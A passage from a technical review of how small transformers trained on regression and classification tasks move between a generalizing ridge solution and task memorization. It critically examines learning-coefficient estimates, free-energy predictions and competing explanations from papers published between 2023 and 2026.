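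They suggest that a bias toward simplicity might explain it. This would explain why the ridge solution comes first, if it is the simpler one, but not why it later disappears. Carroll and colleagues renamed the phenomenon "transient ridge" and in 2025 estimated the learning coefficients of both solutions.

### Training with unlimited tasks

By then, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024; first titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*) had already reported λ̂ for a transformer with no fixed set of tasks to memorize. Each training sequence used a new task, which makes the ridge solution optimal. The network had two layers and 51,717 parameters. The problems had D = 4, eight examples and a noise variance of 0.125, and training took 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each.

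The team saved the weights at 190 points and estimated λ̂ at each one with ten SGLD chains of 5,000 steps. They smoothed the results and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve was level, which gave five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
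| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 |

In LR1 the network learned to ignore the examples and predict values close to zero, which is the best guess when the average task is zero. In LR2 it learned to use the examples. During LR3 and LR4 it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. The network showed no clear change in LR5. Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

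The falls in LR3 and LR4 coincided with a collapse of many weights toward zero. Just before its output, the transformer normalizes 64 internal components and multiplies each by a learned weight. A large fraction of these weights went to zero, along with many in the linear map that follows, until only a handful of components fed directly into the prediction. Earlier weights that feed the other components then have little effect on the output, although they still influence the normalization. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in λ̂. In LR4 the collapse spread to normalization layers earlier in the network. Training included no weight decay or dropout, so no explicit penalty drove the weights to zero.

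If every affected direction were of the w² kind, which adds 1/2 to λ, the total fall of 56.4 would mean that about 113 directions became flat. But collapse and a fall in λ̂ don't always coincide. The layer that encodes the inputs began to lose one of its five dimensions near the end of LR2, while λ̂ was still rising, though more slowly.

### When loss and complexity both fall

In the polygon runs and in deep linear networks, complexity only rose during training. LR3 and LR4 don't fit that pattern, and Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory of how networks develop accounts for them. They also saw a smaller dip in a language model with about three million parameters, where λ̂ fell by 1.57 in one stage while the loss fell by 0.18.

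The free energy formula permits such a move but doesn't explain why the network was at the more complex weights beforehand. If the estimates are accurate, the weights at the end of LR4 have both lower loss and lower λ̂ than those at the end of LR2, so the posterior favors them at every sample size unless the constants are very large. At n = 100, the difference in λ̂ alone contributes 56.4 × log 100, or about 260 units of free energy. In that case, there is no critical sample size at which the posterior switches from favoring the LR2 weights to favoring the LR4 weights, and the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis fails for this part of training.

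Hoogland and colleagues make a related point. If two solutions have equal loss, an ideal Bayesian learner wouldn't concentrate on the more complex one in the first place, so a later simplification may reflect a difference between Bayesian learning and gradient training.

### What an estimate measures away from a minimum

The conclusion depends on whether λ̂ tracks λ here. It may not, because a network in the middle of training is usually not at a local minimum, and sampling chains can move to lower loss, as they did in some of the polygon runs. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull toward the starting weights, but they call the reason for this stability an open problem.

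Their sampler settings also matter. The usual rule, β = 1/log n, would have made nβ about 76,000 for their dataset. To keep the sampler stable they used a much smaller value. The listed settings imply about 66.7, with a pull γ of the same size. (A rule elsewhere in the paper gives about 148.)

λ̂ is nβ times the gap between the average loss of the sampled weights and the network's own loss. If the sampled loss had stayed constant, the improvement in the network's own loss would have raised λ̂ by 66.7 × 0.32 = 21.3 in LR1 and by 66.7 × 2.21 = 147 in LR2. The rises in the table are 21.4 and 149, so with these settings the early rise in λ̂ contains almost no information beyond the loss curve. The sampler disturbed the weights so much that what the network had learned barely affected the sampled loss.

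The later falls are different because the sampled loss fell much more than the network's own loss. By the same calculation, the sampled loss fell by about 0.25 in LR3 and 0.71 in LR4. The network had become less sensitive to random changes in its weights, as one would expect if fewer weights mattered.

But greater tolerance can leave λ unchanged. A single weight w with excess loss cw² has a true coefficient of 1/2 for any positive c, but when γ equals nβ, the expected estimate is c/(2c + 1), which is 0.33 for c = 1 and 0.01 for c = 0.01. A weight whose influence shrinks without vanishing can therefore lower λ̂ while λ stays the same. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation requires the collapsing weights to reach exactly zero in the limit of infinite data.

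*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) partly explains why estimates away from a minimum can be stable. It breaks the distribution of training sequences into patterns, or modes, of different strengths. Under certain assumptions, it proves that weak modes hardly affect the estimate because the model's gradients are barely sensitive to them. The sampler then measures the landscape of a simplified data distribution, and weights that aren't at a minimum for the full data may be close to one for the simplified data. The inverse temperature controls how much detail the sampler picks up, and a smaller nβ means less detail. The theory covers sequences of discrete tokens such as text, so it applies to regression with continuous numbers only by analogy.

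The ridge solution has the same problem whenever M is finite. Mixing a small share s of the memorizing prediction into the ridge prediction multiplies the ridge solution's excess loss by (1 − s)², so even a small s lowers the loss. If small changes to the weights can produce such a mixture, the ridge solution isn't a local minimum of the training loss, and its learning coefficient is not strictly defined.

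## Measuring the ridge and memorizing solutions in 2025

If a tradeoff between loss and complexity makes the ridge solution transient, the memorizing solution that replaces it must have a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient. Carroll and colleagues estimated both quantities for each solution to check this.

They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters at each of 24 task diversities, from M = 1 to M = 32,768 and then with unlimited tasks. The problems had eight dimensions, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.125. They used Adam, a relative of SGD that adapts the step size to each weight, for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, or about 154 million sequences. All the networks started from the same random weights, and each larger task set contained all the smaller ones, so M was the main difference between runs. However, they list only one random seed, so the results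 don't show how much a run would vary with a different seed.

### Where the runs ended

Runs with up to 128 tasks ended near the memorizing solution, and runs with 362 or more ended near ridge. The runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two solutions, with their loss still falling very slowly. In runs with 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge and then rose to that of the memorizing solution, the transient pattern Panwar and colleagues had found. With 6 and 8 tasks, the loss on new tasks dipped only partially.

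The next table gives the step at which each network came closest to ridge, defined as the step with the lowest loss on new tasks. The learning rate rose steadily from zero over the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant, so the table also shows how far it had risen by that step.

| M | Closest to ridge at step | Learning rate, share of peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 5% | memorizing |
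| 32 | 3,180 | 6% | memorizing |
| 46 | 3,300 | 7% | memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | 18% | memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | 29% | memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | 59% | in between |
| 362 | 28,300 | 57% | ridge |
| 724 | 39,900 | 80% | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | 100% | ridge |

To see whether behavior on familiar tasks followed the same course, the team recorded each network's predictions on 512 fixed sequences at about 2,200 points in training. All the sequences came from one task included in every task set. Each snapshot contained 8,192 predictions. The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the snapshots vary most, to plot each snapshot as a point in the plane and each run as a curve.

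One axis of the plane mostly tracked progress in training. The other separated ridge from the memorizing solutions, although the analysis used neither formula as an input. With few tasks, the curves went straight to the memorizing solution. As the number of tasks grew, they bent further toward ridge before reaching the memorizing solution, and above the threshold they went to ridge and stayed there.

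The two axes capture only 27.5 percent of the variation, and the same kind of analysis can produce similar bends from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat the bends as meaningful only because they match the fall and rise of the loss on new tasks.

### Predictions from two gaps

As the number of tasks M grows, the loss gap between the two solutions should shrink because the memorizing formula converges to ridge. The gap in learning coefficient should also change, because the memorizing solution's coefficient should rise as the network has more tasks to store, although no derivation supports this. Together, these two changes give three cases.

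| Task diversity | Memorizing solution compared with ridge | Predicted course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | much lower loss, lower λ | straight to memorizing |
| Intermediate | lower loss, higher λ | toward ridge, then to memorizing |
| High | slightly lower loss, much higher λ | to ridge, with no departure before training ends |

The team already knew about the transient runs when it proposed this explanation, so the explanation was partly fitted to them. The coefficients provide the independent check. For example, if λ̂ had been lower for the memorizing solution than for ridge at M = 64, that would have cast serious doubt on the explanation.

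### Losses and coefficients at the end of training

The loss gap between the two formulas shrinks as M grows, and the trained networks reached losses close to those of the formulas they resembled.

With fewer than eight examples, ridge can't determine every direction of an eight-dimensional task, and each missing direction adds about 1 to the squared error. The 16 predictions in a sequence follow 0 to 15 examples, so these errors add up to 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36, or 2.25 per prediction. The memorizing solution only has to identify the right task from a list. For a few hundred tasks, three or four examples are usually enough, so it avoids most of ridge's later errors. By this rough estimate, the gap between the two solutions' errors is about 1 or more at M = 32, at M = 128 and even at M = 362, where training no longer moved the model away from ridge.

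The team could estimate λ̂ only for networks, since a formula has no weights. They used the final weights of the runs up to the threshold to represent the memorizing solution, and the final weights of the unlimited-task run to represent ridge. At low M, the memorizing solution's λ̂ was below ridge's. It rose with M and passed ridge's value as transience set in. At high M, where the networks ended at ridge, λ̂ converged to the value from the unlimited-task run.

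The crossing is the best evidence for the explanation, because the method does not guarantee that it will fall near the onset of transience. The same qualitative pattern appeared in three smaller architectures, which had 128-unit layers with one attention head, 128-unit layers with four heads, and 256-unit layers with four heads. In all three, networks with more tasks came closest to ridge later in training, as long as the approach was transient. The four architectures share the same kind of data and training schedule, so they provide less evidence than four independent experiments would.

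The evidence for the second half of the prediction is weaker. The memorizing solution's λ̂ stopped rising above M = 32, but the explanation holds only if it keeps rising. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the networks may not have fully reached the memorizing solution. There are no estimates above the threshold because no network reached that solution there. The claim that memorizing thousands of tasks has a much higher coefficient than ridge is therefore an extrapolation from estimates that had stopped rising.

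In its review of 2024, Timaeus, the AI safety research organization where two of the authors worked, made the stronger claim that the complexity of memorization grows with the number of tasks, "eventually becoming too costly to learn". The measurements don't support this, since they show no such growth between 32 and 128 tasks and don't reach the range where learning fails.

### Which ridge solution, and on which data

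A learning coefficient is defined for a particular loss function, which depends on the data. Comparing the two solutions under the posterior for 32 tasks therefore requires both coefficients on 32-task data. The paper doesn't specify which data the team used for each estimate. Presumably they used each network's own training distribution, so ridge's value would come from data with unlimited tasks.

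At high M this probably makes little difference, since networks trained on 362 or more tasks gave nearly the same estimates as the unlimited-task network. At M = 32 it could matter a great deal, because ridge may not be a local minimum there, and a sampling chain that starts from it could drift toward the memorizing solution and return a low or even negative λ̂. Running the sampler from the ridge network's weights on data for each M would show how large the problem is.

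The ridge value was also estimated late in training, at step 150,000 of the unlimited-task run, whereas the transient networks came closest to ridge between steps 2,570 and 14,700. In the unlimited-task run, λ̂ declined later in training, much as it had in the stages that Hoogland and colleagues described in 2024. A network that predicts like ridge at step 10,000 may therefore have a higher λ̂ than the final ridge network, which would shrink or even reverse the coefficient gap.

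### How far to trust the estimates

Each estimate came from eight SGLD chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 discarded. The team looked for a range of settings in which λ̂ hardly depended on the step size, then raised nβ as far as they could within that range, to 30.

At this setting, every 30 units of λ̂ correspond to an extra squared error of 1 in the sampled networks, which is comparable to the loss gap between the memorizing and ridge solutions at M = 128. An estimate above about 30 would mean that the sampler had disturbed the networks so much that the difference between the two solutions was minor by comparison.

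This raises the possibility of an artifact like the one in the 2024 estimates, where the network's own falling loss accounted for almost all of the early rise in λ̂. If the sampler had pushed every network up to about the same loss, the networks with the lowest loss of their own would have had the highest λ̂. But the memorizing solution's own loss increases with M, so the artifact would make λ̂ fall as tasks are added. The measured λ̂ instead rises up to M = 32, which suggests a real change in the loss landscape. The artifact could still have helped flatten the curve above 32.

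The chains had not fully converged at the end of the low-M runs, which probably makes those estimates too low. If so, the true crossing is at a smaller M, possibly before transience begins. In the convergence checks, the average loss changed by less than 2 percent between the early and late parts of a chain at 22 of the 25 snapshots examined. The three exceptions were among the chains that looked less settled. Most chains failed a stricter standard test, the Geweke diagnostic, but the team set it aside because it reacted to trends too small to matter in practice.

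### Coefficients during training

Estimates made during training could in principle detect when a network changes solutions. If it moves from a simple ridge solution to a complex memorizing one, λ̂ should rise around the time the network leaves the ridge solution.

For some of the smaller intermediate task diversities, the λ̂ curve had a spike near the step of closest approach. Carroll and colleagues interpret this spike as a move from an early version of ridge to an early version of the memorizing solution. For the larger intermediate diversities, the spike was weaker or missing. In those cases, λ̂ stayed somewhat above the unlimited-task network's curve and finished above it.

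The team suggests that a general decline in λ̂, which affected all the networks later in training, may have hidden the spike at larger M, where the closest approach came near or during the decline. This is plausible, but the clearest sign of the predicted transition still appears in only part of the range where transience occurs.

The spike is also ambiguous where it does appear. Moving from ridge to the memorizing solution at M = 32 lowers the loss by more than 1. With nβ = 30, that drop could raise λ̂ by more than 30 even if the sampled networks' loss stayed the same.

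Carroll and colleagues themselves raise a more basic doubt, that the solutions that steer training may differ from the ones the networks end up in. An intermediate set of weights could attract the network early on before it moves to other weights, and there is no obvious way to find that intermediate set and measure its coefficient. Comparing the final networks would then mean comparing the wrong pair of solutions.

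### When the posterior would have switched

The study did not sample a posterior over weights or predict when the switch would happen, and it claims only a qualitative resemblance between training and Bayesian learning. The free energy formula can still give a rough estimate of when the switch would happen, because each training sequence was new, which makes the number of sequences seen a natural choice for n. The number of inputs seen was not a natural choice in the polygon runs, where SGD reused the same 1,000 inputs.

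The estimates put a limit on the coefficient gap. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of about 8. Unless the sampled networks did even worse than that, λ̂ can't exceed 30 × 8 = 240, and neither can the difference between two estimates. With a loss gap of 1 and a coefficient gap of 240, the switch comes where

n = 240 log n,

which gives n ≈ 1,800. Training passes that point during its second step. The network with 32 tasks came closest to ridge at step 3,180, after 3.3 million sequences, which is about 1,800 times as many. To delay the posterior's switch until then, the coefficient gap would have to be about 217,000.

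The formula is unreliable at small n, but not by enough to explain a factor this large. Using a proper likelihood would make the mismatch worse. The paper's loss is the squared error averaged over 16 predictions. With a noise variance of 0.125, the negative log-likelihood of a whole sequence is 64 times that loss, plus a constant, so the switch would come even earlier.

The way the times grow with M doesn't fit either. The closest approach came 4.6 times later at M = 128 than at M = 32. Since λ̂ was roughly level over this range, the loss gap would have had to shrink by a similar factor to explain this delay, but by the rough calculation it shrank by less than half. Most of the increase happened in one jump, from step 3,300 at M = 46 to step 9,200 at M = 64. One run per M is too few to tell whether the jump is typical.

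The learning-rate schedule makes it harder to compare times, because all the transient networks came closest to ridge during the warm-up, when steps were smaller than later in training. When each was closest to ridge, the network with 128 tasks had taken 4.6 times as many steps as the one with 32 tasks, but its accumulated learning rate was about 21 times as large. A run with a constant learning rate would show how much of the pattern depends on the schedule.

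The tradeoff may explain why a simpler solution comes before a more accurate one, but n can't simply be the number of sequences. If some effective sample size governs training, it must grow far more slowly than the amount of data, and no one has found a rule for calculating it.

### Why training stays at ridge

The results conflict most with the theory at high task diversity. For every finite M, the memorizing solution has a lower loss than ridge, so the theory predicts that it will be preferred once n is large enough, whatever its learning coefficient. But above the task-diversity threshold, the networks remained at ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations and leave the question open.

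The network may be too small to carry out the memorizing solution well enough to beat ridge. If so, the posterior would have no better solution to switch to, so staying with ridge would not count against the theory. In this study, the limit would have to take effect around M = 256. Storage can't be the obstacle, since 362 tasks consist of only 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million parameters, but comparing a prompt with hundreds of stored tasks at once might be harder.

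Network size has some influence, since the three smaller architectures had slightly lower thresholds. But a layer 128 units wide has about a sixteenth as many weights in its main matrices as one 512 units wide, so a network limited by capacity might have shown a larger effect. Raventós and colleagues found that widening their small four-layer network raised the threshold, whereas widening their eight-layer network did not.

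They also tested one version of the capacity explanation, in which a network stores all the tasks imprecisely. They blurred each task in the memorizing formula into a distribution of nearby tasks and chose the amount of blur that gave the lowest error on new tasks. At intermediate diversity, the trained transformers still had lower error on new tasks than this blurred formula, so they were doing more than storing their tasks imprecisely.

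The theory predicts a departure from exact ridge even without full memorization. Ridge predicts zero when it has no examples. A network could instead use the average of the M training tasks for that first prediction, which requires storing only eight numbers and lowers the loss by about 0.5/M per prediction, or 0.0014 at M = 362. Over 154 million sequences, this reduces the free energy by more than 200,000, while the added complexity raises it by perhaps 75. A network with this adjustment would still behave almost exactly like ridge, so the reported results can't show whether the trained network makes it.

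The networks above the threshold might have left ridge if they had trained for longer. The two unfinished runs, at 182 and 256 tasks, fit this explanation and suggest that the exact threshold depends on when training stops. Carroll and colleagues object that networks near the threshold came closest to ridge long before training ended. With 362 tasks, this happened at step 28,300 of 150,000, which left plenty of time to move away.

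That objection applies only near the threshold. From M = 1,024 upward, the networks came closest to ridge in the last 8 percent of training, so they had barely begun to leave it, if at all. The 2025 threshold also differs from the one that Raventós and colleagues found by adding data. Carroll and colleagues look only at where a network is after a fixed amount of training, so some runs that ended at ridge might still leave it with more data.

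The best evidence against the explanation is the long 2023 run of the four-layer network, which left the threshold unchanged. Above the threshold, the learning curves closely followed those of a network trained on unlimited tasks, with no sign that they diverged later.

In Bayesian terms, 154 million sequences are already more than enough to favor memorizing. A coefficient can't exceed half the number of parameters, which is about 1.3 million here. Even if the memorizing solution for 362 tasks had this maximum and ridge had a coefficient of zero, the complexity penalty would be 1.3 million × log(154 million), or about 25 million units of free energy. A loss gap of 1 would outweigh that penalty by contributing about 154 million units in the other direction. Ignoring lower-order terms, the posterior would then overwhelmingly favor memorizing, provided the network can implement it. If more training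 is needed, the reason is that gradient descent is slow to find the memorizing solution.

A network may lose plasticity, with its weights becoming too rigid after an early period for it to change its method. In the 2024 experiments, many weights collapsed toward zero while λ̂ fell. Carroll and colleagues saw a similar fall in λ̂ and note that the threshold lies very roughly where the closest approach to ridge begins to overlap with this fall. If so, networks trained on few tasks would leave ridge before the collapse, while those trained on many would still be near it when the collapse began.

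Of the four explanations, only this one gives a possible mechanism for why transience stops where it does. But the evidence is only that two gradual changes happened at about the same time, and the team inferred the collapse from λ̂ and did not report measuring the weights. A direct test would be to take a network that had settled at ridge with 1,024 tasks and keep training it on only 32 of them. If it had lost its plasticity, it would memorize them much more slowly than a fresh network, or not at all.

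Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Temporal Task Diversity*, a follow-up that shares a co-author, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, with the 2025 study. They trained eight-layer transformers on task sets that changed during training. In one version, each task vector took a small random step at every training step. In another, new tasks replaced old ones at random times. Faster change lowered the threshold, so networks learned ridge at smaller M. But when 32 tasks drifted slowly, the network kept updating its memorized tasks for most of a 524,000-step run.

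Transformers like these can therefore keep memorizing new tasks very late in training. This weakens the idea that training time alone removes plasticity. It doesn't rule out that networks lose plasticity by settling at the ridge solution, because these networks had been memorizing since early in training. These networks were also deeper and narrower than the ones in the 2025 study.

**Non-Bayesian training.** Finally, gradient descent may not follow the posterior. Carroll and colleagues describe the threshold as a possible case of "non-Bayesian pre-training", which is distinct from the non-Bayesian in-context behavior in the 2023 paper's title. The free energy estimates above support this explanation, since neither the time at which networks leave ridge nor their failure to leave it at high M matches the formula's prediction for the number of sequences seen.

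The experiments with changing tasks are further evidence that training can differ from a Bayesian posterior. In them, the network memorizes when the posterior would not, whereas above the threshold in the 2025 study it generalizes when the posterior would memorize. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data, so after a long run with drifting tasks it would have to account for all the tasks seen so far. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues argue that such a learner should end at ridge, because the tasks average out over time to a normal distribution. Their slowest-drifting tasks may not have moved far enough for that average to be complete. Even so, a network that memorizes only the current 32 tasks fits the earlier ones badly, so the posterior would not favor it.

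This explanation is therefore the best supported of the four, but also the least specific. The claim is only that training departs from Bayesian learning, with no account of what training does instead, and it is compatible with any of the other three explanations. Carroll and colleagues hope that a future theory of "dynamic internal model selection" will provide that account, with loss and λ still central. Their paper appears to have remained a preprint, since Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues still cited it as one in May 2026.

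## Other explanations of why generalization fades

The tradeoff between loss and λ is one of several explanations for why a network generalizes first and memorizes later. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) keeps a tradeoff between loss and complexity but measures complexity without using the network's weights. Other groups explain the same sequence by how fast different parts of a network learn. A theory from late 2026 treats the ridge solution as an unfinished version of the memorizing one. If that is right, ridge may not need its own learning coefficient.

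### Complexity as compressed size

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on the regression problem, on predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, and on labeling a noisy item. Each problem has a memorizing predictor, which is based on the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor, which works for any task from the same source. For regression, these are the memorizing and ridge solutions.

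Their model assumes that a network's output is always a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The memorizing predictor has weight p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2.

N is the number of training steps, L_G and L_M are the losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities. The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0.

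To measure K, the team wrote each predictor as a short Python program, bundled it with any data it needs, and compressed the bundle with four standard programs. K is the size in bits of the smallest result. The memorizing predictor for regression needs a table of all the training tasks. With eight numbers per task and 32 bits per number, the table takes about 8,000 bits for 32 tasks and 33,000 for 128, since random numbers hardly compress. The exponent β converts K into a measure of how complex the predictor is for a transformer.

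The other term is the evidence for memorizing. A network's loss typically falls as a power of training time, so the network learns less from later steps than from earlier ones. Adding up these gains gives an effective number of samples proportional to N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence.

### How well three parameters fit

The team fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs separately for each of 72 grids of training time and task diversity. Each grid was built from 11 training runs, and the network width, prompt length and task dimension varied between grids. The team used 80 percent of each grid for fitting and the rest for validation. For regression, the formula explained 97 percent of the variation in the outputs on average.

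That figure somewhat overstates how well the formula works, because the two predictors give similar answers when there are many tasks. A better test is whether p matches the network's position between the two predictors, on a scale from 0 (generalizing) to 1 (memorizing). The correlation was 0.99 for regression, even though the team hadn't fitted p to this scale. But the validation points came from the same runs as the fitted points, so they mainly test interpolation.

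Setting η to zero gives a prediction for when a network is halfway to memorizing:

N = [(K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2 / (γ(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5. Quadrupling the number of tasks then roughly doubles the complexity term and quadruples the time. The loss gap also shrinks as tasks are added, so the time should grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this for the urn task in runs of up to 10 million steps. However, the last two points departed from the predicted curve because the networks approached memorization too slowly.

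For regression, Raventós and colleagues found that the step of closest approach to ridge grew only as M^0.47. Closest approach comes before the halfway point, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the faster-than-linear growth may not hold for every way of timing the change.

With a constant learning rate, some networks also leveled off before they had fully memorized, which is inconsistent with the formula. A decaying learning rate could fix this, but in regression it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. In three of the classification grids, the formula gave memorizing too little weight when there were few items. The team corrected this by multiplying the size of the generalizing program by five.

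Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the task diversity threshold only get closer to ridge. At 256 and 512 tasks, their regression networks moved closer to both predictors, but faster toward the memorizing one. They suggest that every network would eventually memorize. Their result doesn't directly test the earlier claim, however, because they place the threshold where generalization lasts through 100,000 steps, whereas Raventós and colleagues placed it where additional data stops favoring memorization, at thousands of tasks.

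### Compressed size compared with λ̂

The two versions of the tradeoff differ in what they measure and in how much they predict.

| | Free energy with λ̂ | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | n samples | γN^(1−α) effective samples |
| Complexity penalty | Δλ log n | fixed during training |
| Source of the complexity value | sampling near trained weights | program and task table |
| Memorizing complexity, 32 to 128 tasks | roughly level | rises |
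| Parameters fitted to behavior | none | three per grid |
| Prediction | which solution comes first | output at each step and task diversity |

The compressed size predicts far more, but using it assumes that memorizing becomes more complex as tasks are added, which λ̂ was supposed to show. The table grows with every task, whereas the measured λ̂ leveled off above 32 tasks. Either the λ̂ estimates missed a real rise, or the complexity of memorizing in a transformer doesn't track the size of the table.

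λ̂ has an advantage at low diversity. It came out lower for the memorizing solution than for ridge without any correction, whereas the compressed size missed a similar effect in the three classification grids. Wurgaft and colleagues call their simple link between program size and a transformer's own costs a crucial limitation, and suggest measures like the learning coefficient as an improvement.

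Their rule for effective samples could also help the λ̂ explanation. For 32 tasks, the free energy formula predicted the switch at no more than about 1,800 samples, but the network needed 3.3 million sequences. The square root of 3.3 million happens to be about 1,800. If the number of effective samples grew as the square root of the number of sequences, the loss gap would only need to halve to explain the later departure at 128 tasks, and it appears to shrink by nearly that much.

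The square root is simply the power that fits these numbers, however, so the agreement shows only that slow evidence could reconcile them.

Wurgaft and colleagues likewise fitted α to the networks' behavior, although in their derivation α is the exponent of the loss curve and could be measured separately. When they removed α, their formula predicted memorization much too early, as the free energy formula does when every sequence counts as a full sample.

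### Races between circuits

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studies classification with a one-layer transformer. The prompt contains 100 labeled items followed by a copy of one of them without its label. The network can copy the label from the prompt, which works for new items, or recall it from its weights, which works only for the K items in the training data.

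In their simplified model, an attention head copies, a feedforward network recalls, and the output is the sum of the two. At first the head learns very slowly, while the feedforward network memorizes quickly. As memorization reduces the error, it also shrinks the gradient that trains the head. The network learns to copy only if the head's learning speeds up before memorization is nearly complete.

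The time the head needs is proportional to the prompt length, while the time to memorize K items grows as about K^0.7. The threshold number of items should therefore grow as the prompt length to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. The exponent measured in the full one-layer transformer was 1.41. The feedforward network could memorize every dataset tested, up to 50,000 items, so limited capacity can't explain the threshold of about 10,000.

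The race also explains why about 250 runs near the threshold split into two groups, even though they differed only in their random seed. Some learned to copy early and the rest never did. The loss and λ of the two solutions are the same for every seed, so they can't determine which group a run falls into.

To explain the later fade, this account needs a penalty on large weights (weight decay). Once the network can copy, memorization slows but continues, and copying gradually becomes less useful. The penalty then shrinks the attention head until copying disappears. Without the penalty, copying never fades in the simplified model. Weight decay can't be the general explanation, though, since Wurgaft and colleagues produced the fade in the urn task with a decaying learning rate instead.

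### Changing the speed without changing the solutions

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied the problem in Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their two-layer transformers could memorize the training chains or estimate a new chain from the prompt. Either approach could use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighboring states, which gives four strategies. They described a network's behavior as a mixture of the four, but fitted the mixture separately for each training time and number of chains, so the method does not predict behavior at new settings.

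Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied what determines the boundaries in the same setting. Below about 94 chains, the network memorized without first learning the generalizing pair strategy. Above that number, it generalized first, and would later memorize if there were no more than an estimated 7,000 chains.

They then slowed the learning of only the generalizing circuit by rescaling the gradient on part of the first attention layer, and the lower boundary roughly doubled. The rescaling doesn't change the network's outputs for any given weights, so the loss, the learning coefficient and the posterior stay the same. Of the experiments on these transitions, this one gives the clearest evidence that loss and λ don't determine which solution training reaches first.

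Gibson and colleagues attribute the fading of generalization to memorization's lower training loss, as in the loss and λ tradeoff, but they add a limit on capacity. Generalization lasted for a time roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this rule, it lasts 36 times as long at 6,000 chains as at 1,000, and it never ends above 7,000.

The compressed-size formula instead gives a finite time for any number of tasks, as long as memorizing has a lower loss. Only very long runs near the upper boundary could distinguish the two predictions. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a second method, based on the share of chains the network had memorized, gave about 5,000.

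In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a recognized chain into a prediction lowered the limit tenfold, while changing the depth of the part that recognizes the chain had little effect. This supports the idea that using many stored tasks is harder than storing them, although a regression network may be limited by something else.

### A gate and a shared circuit

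Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, also studied classification. In their theory, one predictor uses the prompt and another uses memory, and a gate selects the one with the lower expected error for each input. Copying from the prompt always leaves some error because some labels there are irrelevant. The memory predictor starts out worse but improves on an item each time that item appears.

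The theory is closer to the free energy formula than it looks. With C possible labels, the excess error of memory after N appearances of an item is about

((C − 1)/2) · (log N)/N.

The complexity penalty still applies, but to each item separately. For an item that has appeared N times, the penalty per appearance is (λ log N)/N. With C possible labels, λ = (C − 1)/2, because the table entry for one item has C − 1 free probabilities. For ten labels, this penalty is 0.21 after 100 appearances and 0.03 after 1,000.

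The gate explanation, applied to each class separately, predicts that in-context learning should fade first for common classes and later for rare ones. A comparison of two whole-network coefficients doesn't predict this order, which the experiments showed. With noisier inputs, which make memorizing harder, in-context learning didn't fade at all. Any account based on loss would predict that result, so it doesn't favor the gate explanation.

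Their main experiments varied the dataset size while keeping the number of training steps fixed. The change they observed therefore resembles a Bayesian transition, in which n grows, more closely than the changes during training in the other studies do.

The gate and race explanations both assume that the two methods are separate. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the methods can share parts. They trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. In-context learning was eventually replaced by a hybrid strategy, in which the network remembered each character's label but could output it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt.

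Both strategies used nearly the same second layer. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier snapshots, the networks still switched strategies at the usual time. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the switch stopped. They conclude that the slowly forming hybrid strategy helps in-context learning appear and later replaces it.

Comparing the loss and λ of two finished solutions can't reveal this kind of help. The help matters for the regression results if ridge and memorizing networks also share circuits, because how training reaches ridge would then depend on the solution that replaces it. The experiments on handwritten characters don't establish that these networks share circuits.

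### Ridge as unfinished memorization

The most direct challenge comes from Turnbull and Simon (2026), who studied the regression problem itself in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They analyzed kernel regression, which combines fixed features of its input and never learns new ones. They wrote the memorizing solution as a sum of polynomials in the numbers in the prompt and showed that kernel regression learns the low-degree terms first.

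The degree-one term predicts with the average training task. The degree-three terms add an estimate proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples, which approximates ridge when the prompt is long. Higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as their skewness, and pull the estimate toward individual tasks. A model that learns the terms in order of degree first predicts with the average task, then generalizes, then memorizes.

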